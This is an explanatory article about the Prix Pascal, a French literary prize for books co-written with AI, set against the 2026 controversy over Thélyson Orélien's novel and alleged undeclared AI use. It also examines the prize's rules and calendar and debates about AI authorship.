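# The Prix Pascal: a French literary prize for novels written with AI

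## French literary prizes and the Orélien affair

The Prix Pascal de Littérature IA is a French literary prize for unpublished French-language fiction that a person has co-written with AI. Three technology entrepreneurs, Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentre, announced it on 21 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026), they call it the first prize of its kind and intend it as a challenge to the established prizes, whose organisers are struggling over how to regulate authors' use of AI. The entrepreneurs describe the books as "co-written", while critics, including Dancey-Downs in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, an opinion piece for the British magazine Prospect, use "machine-made", which implies a different view of who wrote them.

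On the same 21 October, the Montreal publisher Les Éditions du Boréal ended its relationship with Thélyson Orélien, whose novel was one of the most successful in France that autumn. Boréal had concluded that he used AI in writing the book, after he had assured the publisher that he had not. The French book world had already been arguing about Orélien for a month.

### The autumn season and its prizes

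French publishers bring out most of the year's ambitious novels during the *rentrée littéraire*, which opens in late August and ends with the big literary prizes of the autumn. Publishers put forward more than 300 novels for the Prix du roman Fnac alone. Few readers can read more than a fraction of them, so the prizes do much to determine which novels get attention. Their juries publish a long list and then a shorter one, which keeps a few titles in public view for two months.

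The Prix du roman Fnac comes first in the calendar. Fnac, a chain of shops that sells books, music and electronics, founded it in 2002, and the 2026 edition was the twenty-fifth. *Le Prix du Roman Fnac* (Cordier, 2026), an explainer on the chain's own magazine site, describes a jury of 400 booksellers and 400 readers from Fnac's membership scheme. They volunteer in the spring and read over the summer, before the books reach the shops. No juror reads every novel. One member of the 2026 jury received six, gave each a mark and justified each mark in writing. The selection narrows to 30 titles, then to five finalists, then to a winner in September. The prize therefore measures how a novel strikes a large number of people who read for work or for pleasure.

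The Prix Goncourt, the most prestigious French literary prize, is awarded by the Académie Goncourt, a small self-contained body of writers, to "the best and most imaginative prose work of the year". Philippe Claudel chairs the academy, and its members include Tahar Ben Jelloun, Camille Laurens, Eric-Emmanuel Schmitt and Pierre Assouline. The winner receives about ten euros from the prize and makes money from sales instead. A Goncourt can raise these by hundreds of thousands of copies, as Murua (2026) notes in *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy*. By comparison, Orélien's novel was considered a phenomenon of the 2026 season when it had sold some 35,000 copies.

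In 2026 the academy announced a first selection of 16 novels on 2 September and set 6 October for its shortlist. *Prix Goncourt 2026* (Negre, 2026) gave 3 November as the date for the winner. Three other major prizes, the Renaudot, the Femina and the Médicis, run in the same weeks, and a novel can appear on the lists of all of them at once, as Orélien's did.

### What a language model does when asked for a novel

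A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and the models of the French company Mistral. Based on all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The program picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "he left his", a model might assign "country" a high probability and "umbrella" a low one, but if the previous page described a rainstorm and a café, the order may well reverse. The same process produces every kind of text, from a shopping list to a chapter of a novel. In training, developers first adjust the model's numerical settings until it predicts existing text well. They then train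 it further on sample answers and ratings of answers, so that it follows an instruction instead of merely continuing it.

A one-line request for a novel leaves nearly everything open, and the model fills the gaps with whatever its training has made probable, down to the characters' names. People who want a better book usually work in stages. They supply characters, a setting and samples of prose they like, then ask for an outline and correct it. Next they have the model draft one chapter at a time, using the outline and earlier chapters, and ask it to rewrite passages that don't work. An agent, a language model set up to carry out tasks in many steps, can plan, draft and revise a whole book with little human intervention.

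Whichever way the person works, the result is plain text. A writer can paste it into a manuscript, rework some of the sentences and send it to a publisher, and nothing on the page will show where it came from. Anyone who wants to find out afterwards has to look for telltale habits in the prose or traces in the writer's computer files. Orélien's accusers started by examining his prose, and his publisher eventually examined his files.

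### From AI-assisted to AI-generated

The phrase "used AI" can describe many different ways of writing a novel. A book is AI-assisted if a person wrote it and used AI for research, advice or correction, with little or none of the final prose coming from the AI. It is AI-generated if a language model produced most or all of the prose. The Prix Pascal uses the term "co-written with AI" for a work in which a person directs a language model that produces some or all of the prose. An AI-generated novel can therefore also be co-written, if a person directed the model.

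In practice, whether an author disclosed using AI has mattered about as much as how much they used. The Japanese novelist Rie Kudan admitted that about 5 per cent of her Akutagawa Prize novel was copied word for word from ChatGPT, and she kept the prize. In March 2026 Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after an AI detector classed it as partly AI-generated. Ballard said that a freelance editor had added the AI text without her knowledge. Thomas (2026) recounts both cases in *Did AI write the French book of the year?*, a column for the British weekly The Spectator, and calls the industry's policy "as clear as mud". That seems fair, since in the autumn of 2026 publishers and juries had not agreed on how much AI help was too much, and they still had to decide about Orélien.

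### *C'était ça ou mourir*

Orélien, 38, is a Haitian-born poet who left Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and lives in Quebec. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") is his first novel. Its hero, Jonas, a poet and schoolteacher in Port-au-Prince, flees the gangs, travels north through Latin America and ends up in Canada. Press reports have described the book as a fictionalised account of the author's own life, but Orélien told Muratore (2026), in *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac*, that it is neither testimony nor autobiography, and that he built it from stories he had heard from exiles in Canada, people around him and associations.

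Boréal received the manuscript in September 2025 and became its Canadian publisher. The Paris house Grasset bought the French rights at auction, reportedly for 300,000 euros, a very large sum for a debut. Publishers in more than 20 countries, including the United States, also acquired the book. Actu Alt Plus' *800 jurés du prix du roman Fnac 2026* (2026) puts French sales at 31,914 copies by the day of the Fnac prize, at least 22,340 of them through bookshops. Two days later, Thomas reported nearly 35,000 in five weeks. By then the novel had won three smaller prizes, the Méduse, the Première Plume and the RomanNews, and was on the Goncourt, Renaudot, Femina and Médicis lists.

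The Fnac prize followed on Monday 21 September. AFP, the French news agency, later placed the award in early September, but Fnac's magazine published its interview with the new winner on the 21st, and *Thélyson Orélien lauréat du prix du Roman Fnac 2026* (2026), in the Haitian daily Le Nouvelliste, gives the same date. The accusation came on the day of the prize, so the 800 jurors had read and marked the book before there was any public suspicion of it.

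In the interview Orélien talked at some length about how he worked, in terms that would have been usual for a prizewinner on any other day. He told Muratore that writing a novel had taught him to cut and rewrite, and that he had given up scenes he was attached to and fine sentences that slowed the story down. He said the book had taken time, solitude and a good deal of doubt.

### The accusation and the Goncourt's decision

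The accusation came from a little-known X account named "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "denounce your Claude"). The name refers to Anthropic's language model and echoes *Balance ton porc*, the French counterpart of the #MeToo hashtag. Whoever ran the account had put passages of the novel through Pangram, an AI detector, and claimed that AI had written almost all of the text. *France's prestigious Goncourt prize drops novel after author accused of using AI* (Reuters, 2026) applies this claim to the whole novel, while *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026), written for The Canadian Press, applies it to the excerpts. A Le Figaro columnist shared the post, and it spread. The essayist Samuel Fitoussi later said that the account was his and that he ran it with others, whom he did not name.

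Both publishers backed their author at first. Grasset categorically denied the allegation and spoke of its "absolute trust" in him. Orélien told the newspaper Libération that he had always loved writing and did not see why he would use a machine. He also said that the campaign had a racial motive and aimed to silence him. Some commentators took up that argument, and for several days the French press debated race and literary merit as much as software. Orélien then said he was putting together a file with his publishers to prove that he had written the book himself, according to AFP's *French literary prize removes novel from longlist after AI claims* (2026).

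Meanwhile, journalists had gone back to his earlier work. On Wednesday 23 September, the Montreal newspaper La Presse reported that a column he published in 2013 was almost entirely a lightly edited translation of a Philippine Star article from a few days earlier. Radio-Canada found phrases from *Le matin des magiciens*, a 1960 book by Louis Pauwels and Jacques Bergier, in a novella that had won Orélien an audience prize in 2010. (Reuters also reported that he borrowed from Pauwels, but in a 2012 short story, and credited La Presse with the discovery.) These texts are all about a decade older than ChatGPT, so none of this bears directly on AI. But it damaged his credibility, and in September the defence rested mostly on his word.

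On Friday 25 September the Académie Goncourt removed the novel, citing both the AI claims and the plagiarism. It said it was protecting the integrity of the prize and of the academy, whose task is to honour "literature written by women and men". On the AI claims it relied on "several credible researchers and journalists", who it said had concluded that the novel was in all likelihood very largely the product of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations*, which carries AFP's text, adds that nobody had established this conclusively and that different detectors gave different results. The academy therefore acted on the plagiarism and on a probability that AI had produced most of the novel. That may be enough for a private jury choosing which books to honour, but it would be weak support for a finding of fraud, which the academy did not make.

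The academy declared itself fully against the "creation of texts generated with the assistance of AI". Taken literally, the phrase combines assistance and generation, the two ends of the scale of AI use, so it is unclear whether a novelist who asks ChatGPT to check a date has broken a rule.

Orélien was removed from the Goncourt's first selection of 16 novels. Several later reports wrongly describe this list as the shortlist, which was not due until 6 October, eleven days after his removal.

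Boréal suspended his promotional tour the same Friday but continued to defend the book. Alexandre Gefen, a researcher at the French national research centre CNRS who has co-written a book on AI in the cultural sector, told AFP that the case was unprecedented in France and would not be the last.

### Boréal's investigation

Orélien gave his fullest answer in October, in a statement to AFP that called the allegations "slander and heresy". He said he had started the book late in 2017, "on the corner of a table", and had finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. If so, the draft existed about three years before ChatGPT's public release. On 13 October Boréal published a statement in which he repeated these dates and said again that AI had written no part of the novel. The publisher announced that the book would stay on sale. *Quebec publishing house stands by author amid AI allegations*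 (Glorieux, 2026) reports that Boréal also conceded it could not independently check the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when it received the text.

That concession left six years unaccounted for. A dated draft from 2019 would have shown that Orélien had written such a novel without a language model, but not what he did to the text before sending it to Montreal, by which time chatbots that could rewrite it were widely available. To account for those years he needed dated intermediate versions, which the promised file should have contained.

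Orélien stopped collecting evidence within days, Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* on 17 October. Boréal said that it had supported his effort and respected his decision, although it would have preferred to give definitive answers. It also confirmed that sales had slowed since the controversy began, but gave no figures. The publisher had run out of copies and planned a new printing for the following week.

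On Wednesday 21 October, Boréal ended its professional relationship with Orélien and said that it would neither reprint the novel nor publish anything else by him. It had collected all the working versions of the book and hired an outside party to analyse them. The central finding, quoted in The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026), was "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents". Metadata is information stored in a computer file about the file itself, such as its creation date, its author's name or the program that produced it. It does not appear on the page, and a writer may not know that it is there.

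Many outlets said in their headlines that Orélien "used AI to write" the novel, and AFP reported that Boréal had "confirmed" it. Boréal's statement said only that new information, "confirmed over the past few days", indicated the use of AI in the writing process. Boréal did not know how much AI he had used and said it would probably never have a definitive answer. Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, on the French technology site Clubic, rightly wrote the next day that the traces are important new evidence, different in kind from a detector's score, but do not show what the AI did. Such a tag might come from a chapter that a model drafted, one pasted paragraph of background on a border crossing, or a round of corrections. Neither AFP nor Reuters reported which documents carried the tags, how old those documents were, or which program had left them.

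Orélien has made several denials, and the metadata counts against some more than others. Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026) quotes Boréal as saying that he had assured it he "had never used such tools", and that this was now "proven false". Boréal is right if the tags are what its analysts took them for, and a false assurance is reason enough for a publisher to part with an author. Ndongo's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien* includes part of the French statement, in which Boréal stresses that he gave the assurance more than once. He also claims that AI wrote no part of the book, which tags in some of the drafts cannot refute. Dancey-Downs reports that he acknowledged using AI for research but denied using it in his writing, though she does not say when. That account would put him at the AI-assisted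 end of the scale and would fit the metadata, but it conflicts with what Boréal says he told the company.

Here is where the parties stood once Boréal had made its announcement:

| Point | Orélien | Boréal |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI | Acknowledges research use, according to Dancey-Downs | Says he had denied all use, and that the metadata disproves the denial |
| AI prose in the novel | Denies it | Does not know, and expects never to know |
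| Origin of the text | Begun in 2017, full draft in 2019 | Cannot verify anything before 12 September 2025 |
| Plagiarism in earlier texts | Admits it | Not a stated ground for the break |

He has not changed his position on the prose. After the break, he insisted that "the book was written by me" (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 22 October 2026).

Boréal's decision not to reprint applies only to its own edition. Grasset publishes the French edition, and it declared its "absolute trust" in September, when the case against the author consisted of a detector's score and some old plagiarism. The AFP and Reuters reports of 21 October include no new statement from Grasset, from Fnac about the prize its 800 jurors had awarded, or from any of the foreign publishers that had bought the book.

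## What the Prix Pascal asks for and how it is judged

Entrants to the Prix Pascal must declare their use of AI when they submit a book, whereas Boréal had to hire outside analysts to find traces of AI in Orélien's files. Books written without AI are not eligible. Otherwise, the prize follows the usual form of a French literary prize, with a jury of literary people choosing finalists and then a winner. Unlike the Goncourt, it also requires that the book do some good in the world. Several rules were still unfinished when the organisers announced the prize in October 2026, and they changed two of them within days.

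The prize is named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician and philosopher who invented a mechanical calculator at nineteen and later wrote the *Pensées*, a classic of French prose. The Prix Pascal home page quotes a remark from that book that the arithmetical machine produces effects closer to thought than anything animals do, but does nothing that would lead anyone to credit it with a will. Drawing on this remark, the organisers ask what becomes of a work when one party wills it and another carries it out. The same division shapes the criteria they give the jury.

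### The founders and their interests

AFP's launch report, which The Straits Times carried, describes Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentré only as tech entrepreneurs. Biographies published elsewhere under the same names fit that description. They probably describe the same people, based on the names and, for Rodriguez and Serviant, a business link between them.

Rodriguez co-founded Avolta Partners, a Paris investment bank for technology companies, in 2013. He handles mergers and fundraising there, with a focus on sustainability, gaming and Web3 (online services that run on blockchains), according to *Philippe Rodriguez*, a profile on the digital-finance site The Big Whale. He was president of the association Bitcoin France for several years. Avolta is now part of the financial group Alantra, and Rodriguez co-chairs Metacircle, a think tank on the metaverse, according to *Philippe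 Rodriguez*, a 2026 speaker biography from Paris Blockchain Week. He has also written books on blockchain and the metaverse. The latest book listed on *Philippe Rodriguez*, his author page at the publisher Dunod, is *Comment la technologie peut sauver la planète* ("How technology can save the planet"), whose theme is close to the condition that the Prix Pascal sets for entries.

Serviant has spent more than twenty years building, running and investing in internet companies. The Paris Fintech Forum's 2020 biography, *Albin Serviant*, lists his part in iBazar, which eBay bought, and Musiwave, which Microsoft bought, as well as his time as head of the flat-share service EasyRoommate. He has also worked with Avolta.

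*Gilles Mentre*, from Harvard's Ash Center, describes Mentré as a philosopher who studies direct democracy and internet voting and teaches at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and Harvard. He received his doctorate in 2025. Before that, he spent ten years as a civil servant and diplomat, partly as an adviser to the French president. He also co-founded Electis, an open-source online voting platform, which is presumably what makes him a tech entrepreneur.

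No AI company appears in any of these biographies. Rodriguez and Serviant earn their living from technology companies and would probably benefit if the public viewed AI more favourably, but so would any technology investor in Paris. Entrants may use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral, LLaMA or any other large language model, which is some evidence that the contest does not exist to promote one company's product.

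### The three parts of an entry

Entrants submit a seed, a manuscript and a technical file at the same time, each through its own online form. They need no publisher or literary record, and they can live anywhere and hold any nationality, but the book must be in French. The organisers admit any *personne physique ou morale*, a legal term for individuals and for entities such as companies and associations. A software firm could therefore enter a novel, although the manifesto refers throughout to an author.

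An engineer in Dakar, for example, might want to write about a fishing village that has to vote on whether to move inland as the sea rises. Her seed (*graine*) would set out that idea in about 4,000 characters, or two pages, as a plain summary, a dialogue, a poem or a scenario. The organisers also say that a seed may be a word, a sentence or a number, which is hard to reconcile with two pages. If she won, they would publish her seed, with her agreement, to contribute to the debate about co-writing. The other entrants' seeds would stay confidential.

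Manuscripts should be about 300,000 characters long, including spaces, which makes a shortish novel. The early version of the rules asked for "between" 300,000 characters but gave no second figure, and the organisers later corrected the wording to "of the order of". Entrants submit a PDF with a title, page numbers and the back-cover text. It must not include the author's name, so that the jury judges the book rather than the author's career.

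The organisers also changed two other requirements. In their statement to AFP they asked for an unpublished work of fiction, and on 21 October the Prix Pascal site also required the text to be unpublished. By 25 October the site listed self-published books as eligible, including those already on sale through Amazon's self-publishing service, and excluded only books from traditional publishers. Non-fiction was also eligible, and the organisers "particularly encouraged" essays, biographies and memoirs. The page description shown by search engines still described the award as a prize for the best work of fiction.

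Both changes make it easier to find entries quickly. Someone who started on the opening day had six weeks to produce a book, while someone with a self-published AI novel already on Amazon only had to fill in the forms. But both changes also make it harder to keep entries anonymous. A juror who pastes a sentence from a self-published book into a search engine may well find the author's name, and the organisers have not explained how they would prevent that. Memoirs also tend to reveal who wrote them.

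Unlike ordinary prizes, the Prix Pascal asks for a technical file (*dossier technique*), in which the entrant declares which language model she used and describes the agents or the prompt. The organisers say that her choice of model is information for the jury and cannot disqualify her.

As the home page describes it, the file covers "the prompt", in the singular. An engineer who worked in stages may have written hundreds of prompts, and she would have to decide for herself which ones to report. The description also doesn't require her to state how much of the final prose came from the model. Without that information, the files can't show what share of such books is due to the machine, which the organisers hope in their manifesto to learn from a few years of the prize.

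The organisers have also set no minimum for the AI's contribution. A novelist who wrote every sentence herself and asked a chatbot for advice on the plot could describe the book as co-written and enter it, whereas the Académie Goncourt might reject the same book because of that advice. Entrants gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, as writers are usually tempted to do, and might gain something by exaggerating it. It is unclear whether anyone could check an entrant's declaration, and publishers face the same problem.

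### A useful book

Before listing any criteria, the organisers require that the work be useful, sound a warning, or help in an original way to solve one of the ecological, social or ethical challenges that threaten humanity. The Prix Pascal manifesto justifies this condition on the grounds that AI now solves mathematical problems that had defeated everyone, and that the organisers are asking it for a text that moves humanity towards wisdom and towards preserving itself and its environment. They add that language models have made wordplay and ingenious devices easy to produce, so a clever procedure with nothing to convey does not amount to a work.

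How much this condition excludes depends on which of the manifesto's phrases a juror gives weight to. The engineer's village novel passes on any reading because it warns of an ecological danger. *C'était ça ou mourir*, with its gangs and its long flight north, would pass as a social warning. A comic novel about a failing marriage doesn't help with any threat to humanity, so it would fail on a strict reading, which limits the contest to novels with a cause. But under the manifesto, a book also qualifies if it leaves the reader with "a new understanding", as a good comic novel about a marriage does. Read that generously, the condition excludes almost nothing that a literary jury would want to honour. The first jury will have to choose between these readings, and its choice will matter more to entrants than most of the written rules.

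### Creativity and new methods

A book that satisfies the condition is then judged on two criteria, the first of which is creativity. Under the manifesto, the book must have a form, a voice or a construction that nothing in existing literature gave reason to expect, and a skilful recombination of known elements is not enough. This is a severe test for any novelist, and especially for one working with a language model. The model writes by choosing likely continuations, so most of the unexpectedness will have to come from the person.

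According to the manifesto, creativity in its highest form undoes a convention of the book, such as the fixed order of the pages, the stability of the text from one reading to the next, or the separation between writer and reader. The organisers do not require this, and their PDF format limits it, since a PDF has a fixed page order and shows the same words at every reading. An entrant could still tell readers to jump about in the text, but she could not submit a novel that rewrites itself for each reader, which is the obvious possibility that language models add to print. Reordering the pages is also an old idea in French. In 1962 Marc Saporta published *Composition n° 1*, a novel on loose sheets for the reader to shuffle.

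The second criterion is new methods. The author must have produced the book in a way that nobody had used before, and must describe it in the technical file precisely enough for another author to use and modify it. Suppose the engineer sets up a separate agent for each of twelve villagers and gives each one only the facts that villager would know. She has the agents argue about the move and builds her chapters from the transcripts. Another writer could repeat that with a mountain village or a shipyard, so the description is precise enough. Whether the method is new is harder to judge. Many people who write with AI keep quiet about it, and the jury has no register of their methods to consult, so in practice it can only judge whether a method is new to its five members.

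The rules fall short of the aim in another way. Other authors need to read about a method to build on it, but the home page mentions publishing only the winner's seed, which contains the idea of the book, and not the technical file, which contains the method.

According to the manifesto, both criteria concern conception. The organisers argue that what a machine can execute changes from year to year, while the author remains answerable for their own decisions. The jury is therefore supposed to judge the form, the constraint and the ordering of material that the author chose. It would give the engineer credit for the twelve agents with their partial knowledge and for what she kept of their quarrels, but little for a fine sentence that one of them happened to produce.

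On the home page, the organisers give the jury different instructions. The jurors assess the "aesthetic, narrative and stylistic" quality of the manuscripts and choose the winner on the quality of the work alone, and the organisers insist that the prize is not a technology contest. A beautifully written family saga with a conventional plot, drafted by ordinary prompting, could win under these instructions but would fail both of the manifesto's criteria. An essay or a biography, which the organisers now encourage, fits the manifesto's demand for usefulness rather well but fits the home page's narrative criterion less well. The organisers do not say on either page which instructions prevail or how much weight each criterion carries.

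### The jury and the prize money

The prize had no jury at launch. The organisers promised five members, chosen from writers, critics, publishers, philosophers and journalists, and said they would name them in early November. According to the manifesto, the jury will also include people who know the AI tools "from the inside", but the list of professions doesn't include engineers or programmers. This matters for the second criterion, because a juror who has never built an agent will struggle to tell a new method from a standard one with a new name.

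The jury alone names the winner, and nobody can appeal its decision. If the votes are tied, the president's vote counts for more. With five voters, a tie can happen only if someone abstains or the votes split among three or more books, which is quite possible with ten finalists.

What the winner receives was also unclear. AFP reported on 21 October that the organisers had declared no prize money. In their manifesto and on their home page, the organisers offer a *dotation* (endowment) without giving an amount, but in the questions and answers further down the home page they list only publication and media attention. Two days after the launch, Blick's *Le Prix Pascal, premier concours de littérature par IA, est lancé* (2026), a report from the Swiss news agency ATS, mentioned a financial reward, also without a figure.

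The two pages also differ on publication. The questions and answers say that the winner "obtains" it, but in the manifesto the organisers say only that they will work to get the manuscript published. For an unknown writer, this difference matters more than a few thousand euros. Neither page names a publisher, and autumn 2026 was a difficult time to offer a French publisher a novel written with AI.

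### More reading than the calendar allows

The dates come from the home page, the manifesto and the statement that the organisers sent to AFP, and they do not agree.

| Step | Home page | Other statements by the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| Entries open | 20 October | 2 November (manifesto) |
| Jury's names | Early November | |
| Entries close | Late November | 30 November (to AFP) |
| Ten finalists | Late November | |
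| Ceremony | Early December | Mid-December (to AFP) |

Blick reported on Friday 23 October that the contest had begun that Tuesday, the 20th, so the manifesto's opening date of 2 November is probably left over from an earlier plan. The conflicting dates for the ceremony are only a week or two apart, but that is most of the time the jury has for reading.

A French word takes up roughly six characters, including the space after it, so a manuscript of 300,000 characters has about 50,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a juror would need three hours and twenty minutes to read it. If 100 people enter, a juror who reads every manuscript would spend about 333 hours, or more than eight 40-hour weeks. With 30 entries, the reading would take 100 hours.

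Entries close on 30 November, and the jury chooses its ten finalists in late November. Taken literally, these dates mean the jury must choose on the day the last manuscripts arrive. If the first round instead ran until a ceremony on 15 December, the five jurors would have to read for 22 hours a day to finish 100 manuscripts in fifteen days. Starting in early November would help only with the manuscripts already submitted, and people tend to enter contests at the last moment.

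The jury could divide the manuscripts. Each member would read twenty, which would take about 67 hours, but one person's taste would then decide whether a book got past the first round. The Fnac prize avoids this by spreading the season's novels over 800 readers and a whole summer.

Judging could also begin with the seeds. At 4,000 characters, a seed takes less than three minutes to read, so a juror could read 100 in an afternoon. This is the only kind of first round that fits comfortably into the published dates, although the organisers have not said that they plan one. It would suit the manifesto's emphasis on conception, but most manuscripts would be eliminated before anyone had read them, although the contest's home page promises a decision on the quality of the work. The final round would be easier to schedule, since ten manuscripts take about 33 hours to read.

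As of 5 December 2026, no known news report had named the jurors, given the number of entries, listed the finalists or announced a winner. The organisers may have posted some of this on their own site. If the ceremony is in mid-December, as they told AFP, the winner is not due yet. But according to the calendar on the home page, the finalists should already have been announced, and the jurors a month before them.

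### Before or after the scandal

The prize's timing made it look like an answer to the Orélien affair, and Jonniaux (2026) linked the two in the headline *Après le scandale Goncourt, ce prix veut récompenser le meilleur roman IA*. The accusation against Orélien appeared on 21 September, and two days later RTL's *Tout repose sur la confiance avec l'auteur* (2026) described the affair as the breaking of a taboo about AI in publishing. Three entrepreneurs who saw that coverage would have had a month, which is enough time to design a prize, put up a website and write to AFP.

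The site suggests an earlier start. On 21 October, its most recent blog posts were dated 30 August, 2 September and 3 September, all before the accusation. The last is about whether a literary critic can recognise a text written by an AI, which became the main question of the French literary season less than three weeks later. The posts are numbered 40 to 42, so there should be many earlier ones. On the same day, the link to the prize's full rules led to a file labelled version 6, which would be unusual for an improvised contest.

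This evidence is not conclusive, because a website's owner can put any date on a post, and the titles show an interest in AI and literature, not a plan for a prize. Still, the list of recent posts stops on 3 September, and someone inventing a history for the project after the scandal would probably have kept posting through September and October, when newspapers were covering the subject widely. Most likely, the founders had been working on the idea over the summer and the scandal gave them an audience for it.

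### The claim to be the first

AFP attributed this claim to the founders. Jonniaux and Blick both repeated it as fact, though contests in other countries had been accepting machine-generated fiction for about a decade.

The Hoshi Shinichi Award, a Japanese prize for short science fiction run by the newspaper company Nikkei, accepts entries from AI as well as from people. In 2016, a story a university team had produced with software passed the first round of judging. The award is a general one that also admits AI, so it does not refute the founders' claim. In the same year, Dartmouth College in the United States began a set of "creative Turing tests", in which programs generated short stories and sonnets and judges tried to tell them from human work. Those contests required the use of a program, but they tested whether programmers could fool readers, and the texts were short.

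The closest precedent is a Japanese literary award that in 2022 invited stories written with AI Novelist, a Japanese text-generating service, and made using AI a condition of entry. The founders' broad claim to be first is therefore wrong. They can defend a narrower claim, that theirs is the first prize for book-length works in French written with any model the author chooses.

The Prix Pascal has a competitor, the Prix Thélyson-Orélien des nouvelles écritures ("of new forms of writing"), which is for books written by an AI. Its site is in French and English, and its deadline is 31 October 2026, a month before the Prix Pascal's. The organisers say that the name is satirical but the prize money is real, and that Orélien has not endorsed the prize but is invited to the ceremony, where he will have the best seat. The prize must have launched after he became famous, since it is named after him,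 but the exact date is unclear, so either prize could have opened first.

Because AI writes quickly, the satirists expect more books than anyone could read. They leave the first selection to prediction markets, in which people bet on what the jurors will think of each book. The markets pick about ten finalists, and the highest-ranked book wins the Grand Prix of $5,000, plus whatever donors add. Human jurors read the finalists in full and give $1,000 to their favourite.

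## The case for a prize for books written with AI

The founders of the Prix Pascal first proposed an AI version of the Goncourt, but the Goncourt academy flatly refused. Internazionale's *La letteratura ai tempi dell'ia* (2026), which the Italian weekly credits to Le Monde, adds that the academy's chair, Philippe Claudel, wants to change its rules to exclude the use of AI. The founders therefore make their case on their own site, where the Prix Pascal manifesto lists five aims: to get from AI a work that helps humanity progress, to have people who love literature learn the tools, to bring French letters and French AI together, to admit people whom written language has kept out, and to measure how AI writing develops. They take no position on whether machines will surpass writers. On their home page they also make an argument about secrecy, which the events of the autumn considerably strengthened.

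### Secrecy

The organisers of the Prix Pascal write on its home page that AI is already in writing workshops, manuscripts and bookshops, "souvent en silence" (often in silence). French novelists do have a reason to keep quiet. One who admits to using AI may lose a prize or a publisher, while one who says nothing faces that only if someone finds out. This penalises honest authors and leaves juries guessing about the rest. A contest that requires authors to disclose their use of AI removes the penalty, at least within the contest, and if the organisers keep their promise to find the winner a publisher, readers will get a book openly written with AI.

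The Goncourt academy cut its list to eight novels on 6 October, and all eight went through the detector Pangram, according to RTL's *De l'IA cachée dans les romans du Goncourt ?* (2026). Four weeks later the prize went to Philippe Jaenada, who admitted using AI in his novel to "play with reader", according to Euronews' *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* (2026). A detector can at best estimate how much of a text came from a model. No software could have supplied Jaenada's purpose, which matters more to a reader. His admission also makes Claudel's plan awkward, since a rule against all use of AI would have barred the academy's latest winner.

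But a prize of this kind only reaches writers who are willing to declare their use of AI. A novelist who hides a model's prose in the hope of winning the Femina has no reason to enter the Prix Pascal, so the undeclared use that worries the organisers would stay hidden. Entrants make their declarations to the jury, with no promise that readers will see them.

Publishers could do more by asking every author the same questions, with separate answers for research, correction and prose. Blick reports that Orélien told Libération he had used AI only for research, and a signed form would at least have shown whether he told Boréal the same. The argument from secrecy is strong for declaration but weaker for a separate prize. A separate prize could even do harm if other juries used it as an excuse to ban all use of AI, because authors who had used it only a little would then have nowhere sensible to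 declare it.

### Who decides and who executes

The organisers reward what an author obtains beyond the ability to produce a text with AI. They write in the manifesto that this ability is available to anyone and proves nothing. They see the author's work as conception, direction, choice and rejection.

The engineer in Dakar with her village novel shows how much this can cover. She decides what each of the twelve villagers knows. She throws out nine drafts of the voting scene because the old fisherman gives in too easily, and she ends the book before anyone counts the ballots. Someone else using the same model would not have produced that book. If the ending fails, she is at fault, so it would be odd to give her no credit for what works. Film directors likewise receive credit for films in which they don't act or operate the camera.

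But a novelist makes many of the important decisions while writing sentences. At the lengths the rules set, an entrant who wrote only the seed and accepted whatever the model produced would have written the equivalent of 1.3 per cent of the book. The model would have determined the rest, including where a joke falls and which word ends a chapter. Novelists often discover what their book is about through such choices, so conception in that sense continues until the last page. An entrant who rejects and redirects the model's output hundreds of times regains much of this control. The argument therefore holds only for some entrants, depending on how they worked.

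The organisers also weaken their own case by asking for books that a human alone could hardly reproduce and that the author would not have written alone. If a book's merit lies in something no unaided person could have done, part of that merit came from the machine, and a jury cannot credit all of it to the author's conception.

### What carries over from Oulipo

French literature has a long history of writing by rule. In 1960 the writer Raymond Queneau and the engineer François Le Lionnais founded the group Oulipo, short for *Ouvroir de littérature potentielle* ("workshop of potential literature"). Its members invent constraints, or formal rules for composing a text, and offer them to any writer who wants them. The Prix Pascal's demand for a method that another author can take up and modify is close to this practice, although the organisers' manifesto does not mention Oulipo. Their second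 aim, which rests on the claim that people get to know AI only by using it, is also close to Oulipo's practice.

Queneau's *Cent mille milliards de poèmes* (1961) is probably the best precedent that supporters of the prize could cite. He wrote ten sonnets on the same rhymes, and the publisher cut the pages into strips so that a reader can combine any of the ten first lines with any of the ten second lines, and so on. Fourteen lines with ten choices each give 10¹⁴ poems, the hundred thousand billion of the title. Queneau cannot have read more than a tiny fraction of them, yet nobody doubts that he is their author. Evidently, a text's author need not have seen it. However, Queneau wrote all 140 lines himself, whereas someone who prompts a language model sets the rule and leaves the lines to the model.

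Georges Perec's *La Disparition* (1969), a novel of some 300 pages without the letter *e*, counts against the organisers' view that authorship lies mainly in conception. The idea takes one sentence to state, and writers had been leaving out letters since antiquity, so on that view Perec would deserve little credit. People admire him because he carried the idea through a whole novel in French, where it rules out *le*, *de*, *et*, *je* and *elle*. If a program had produced the same pages, they might be just as entertaining, but readers would have nobody to admire for writing them.

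In other Oulipian procedures, the rule determines nearly all of the finished text. Jean Lescure's S+7 replaces every noun in a text with the seventh noun after it in a dictionary. Two people with the same text and the same dictionary get the same result, so anyone can see exactly what the author chose. A language model usually gives different prose each time, even from the same prompt, and its maker may withdraw it within a year or two, so a method that worked for this year's winner may not work for the next writer who tries it.

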